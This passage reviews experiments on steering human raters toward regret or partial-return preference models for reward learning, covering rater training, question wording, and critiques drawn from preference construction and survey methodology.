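In the second experiment, each group had 10 people who judged 50 pairs each, and the groups saw the same 500 pairs. One group learned to calculate the partial return, called the "score so far". Another learned to add the best score still available to that score, giving the "biggest possible final score". Both clips in a pair began on the same square, so this total ranks them exactly as regret does.

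The two rules give different answers for the earlier example of a van five moves from its destination. The first group should choose the clip where the van drives away and ends on a coin, and the second should choose the clip where it drives towards the destination.

People practised the calculation, studied a worked example and judged practice pairs with feedback. The instructions also warned the partial-return group against choosing a path because the van "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future". In the main task, the question named the statistic, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment tested the training and a new question together.

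Choices moved towards the target model in both trained groups (p < 0.01), by 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret. People who received no training finished in about half the time. The groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced anyone who misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive. This removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game.

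Following a model more closely did not always lead to a better reward function. The regret group's choices improved learning with the regret model. But a program that assumed summed reward often failed to learn a good reward function from people who had just learned to add up rewards.

The researchers again attribute this to the undetermined constant, because the clips in most pairs had the same length. To test this, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, and had a program label them by summed reward. Near-optimal driving then became more common at every dataset size, while learning with the regret model hardly changed. This supports the explanation but doesn't show how people would have judged the added pairs.

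The program that assumed summed reward learned good reward functions from the regret group's choices, even without the added pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it learned optimal advantages and used them as rewards, the harmless mistake that Knox and colleagues described in 2023. If so, a designer who assumes summed reward may sometimes do better with raters who judge by regret than with raters who judge by summed reward.

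### Training in one game and judging another

A designer trying to learn an unknown reward function cannot train raters on the correct scores for that task. So in a follow-up experiment, people were taught to calculate a score in the delivery game and then judged clips of a space game with different rewards. Each group again had 10 people.

The partial-return training carried over (p < 0.01), and agreement with that model was 26 points higher than in the control group. The regret training made no measurable difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0. Both differences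 were significant (p < 0.05).

A rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so the difficulty of the calculation may matter more than tiredness. To calculate regret in the space game, people had to find the best route from the end of each clip, using costs they had only just learned. There was also less room for improvement, since 73% of choices in the space game already matched regret without any steering, and training had raised the figure to only 75% in the delivery game. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

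Both kinds of training improved the rewards learned in the space game. This is puzzling for regret, because training people to follow the regret model had not brought their choices closer to it. The researchers compared the learning curves by eye, without a significance test, and with 10 people per group the improvement could be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

The cheapest method is to change the question and leave everything else alone. The researchers tried these wordings:

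| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |
| Change in expected return | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" |

In the ordinary delivery game, with 9 people per group, the question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by 10 points (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no significant effect on agreement with regret (p = 0.685). With either question, people's choices still seemed to depend on how much the van's position had improved, so asking about immediate outcomes did not stop them from looking ahead. Learning improved with both questions.

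Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the two steering questions by voting among themselves, without testing candidates on raters, so better wordings may exist. One question they rejected, "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", expresses the summed-reward assumption more exactly because it rules out any value after the clip.

Another follow-up, with 10 people per group, used the delivery game with tunnels. Neither steering question significantly moved choices towards the model it was meant to encourage. Agreement with regret was almost 5 points lower among people who answered the question about decision-making. The question meant to encourage judgements of change in expected return significantly moved choices towards regret instead. Perhaps the phrase "to start with" led people to judge the decision, by asking themselves whether the path was a sensible opening move.

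The learned rewards improved with the question about where to start, but improved with the question about decision-making only for larger datasets. A designer therefore cannot assume that raters will understand a question as intended, or that a question that works in one task will work in another.

### What this means for the search for a true model

These experiments make it less likely that people have a single way of comparing clips. In the training experiment, people knew the same rewards and judged the same pairs, but their agreement with partial return was 53.7% or 75.5% depending on what they had learned and which question they answered. So when a study finds that people judge by regret or by summed reward, the result partly reflects their instructions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors and the participants in the 2022 study had different instructions, so the two groups could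 have followed different models without either being unusual.

In the three main experiments, each model fitted the choices of the group steered towards it better than those of any other group. This is evidence that the steered groups did not simply understand the rewards better, because then their choices should have fitted both models better.

People were still easier to train to follow some models than others, and the control groups' choices suggest that their default is closer to regret. After the training in the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Regret therefore better describes how people judge these games when nobody has trained them to follow a model, though no model describes their judgments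 under every instruction.

The proposal assumes that people have a fixed reward function and that only the way they express it changes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether people always have a settled preference to express. They review research showing that people often construct a preference while answering. For example, someone may choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher score when rating them separately.

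Ghafouri and colleagues found large inconsistencies in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

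These were ratings of text, not choices between clips, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But if wording can change how harmful a request seems, a new question might also change the reward function, which was meant to stay the same. The grid experiments could not detect this because the researchers had told participants the rewards.

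### Preference collection as survey design

Survey researchers have long studied how a question's wording affects the answer. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI developers should draw on this work, since few of them are trained in data collection. The slides for *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) match concepts from the two fields. A survey designer asks whether a question measures the intended construct, and an AI developer should likewise ask whether a label reflects the intended concept.

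For comparisons of clips, the segment statistic is part of that concept. A rater who is asked which clip shows better behaviour and answers by regret has answered the question well. The error arises when the program treats the answer as a report of summed reward. The designer can correct this by changing either the program or the question.

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Developers collect and combine people's judgements, as in a survey, but the result also determines what a language model is allowed to produce. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good, and filter out or merge disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of established survey standards, including those for checking that a question measures what it should.

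On this view, developers already steer raters through their instructions, usually without considering which preference model those instructions encourage. Outsiders can rarely check this. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on highly detailed instructions, but preference collection is among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data.

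### Whether steering distorts what people want to say

It is unclear how well these methods would work outside the experiments. Participants could add up the rewards because the researchers had taught them the values, but someone comparing two robot movements or two conversations has no such numbers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that partial return may be hard to explain for language model outputs. They tested wording alone partly for this reason, but it had the weakest effects. The clips lasted three moves at most, and the later experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. The significance tests compared individual choices, so a few people who followed the instructions unusually well or badly could have affected the results more than the p-values suggest.

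Steering could also prevent people from reporting important things they know. Under a strict "score so far" rule, a rater has to prefer the car speeding towards a wall to the car that escapes with a scrape, because the crash has not happened yet. This does no harm if other clips show crashes, since the program can learn from them that crashes are bad. If no clip shows a crash, the rater knows about the danger but can't express it under the rule. Steering towards regret has a different drawback, because people have to judge what the best action would have been even when they don't know.

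It may also be impossible to ask a neutral question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Dandekar and colleagues deliberately used a similar effect. They told even their control group that the answers would help improve a self-driving car, so that people would think about how a learning agent might behave instead of just rating the clips.

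Designers can at least ask raters whether they agree with the rule, as in the training experiments. Average agreement with partial return was 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. People who follow a rule they only half agree with may give answers that fit the program's model better but reflect their own view of the behaviour less well.
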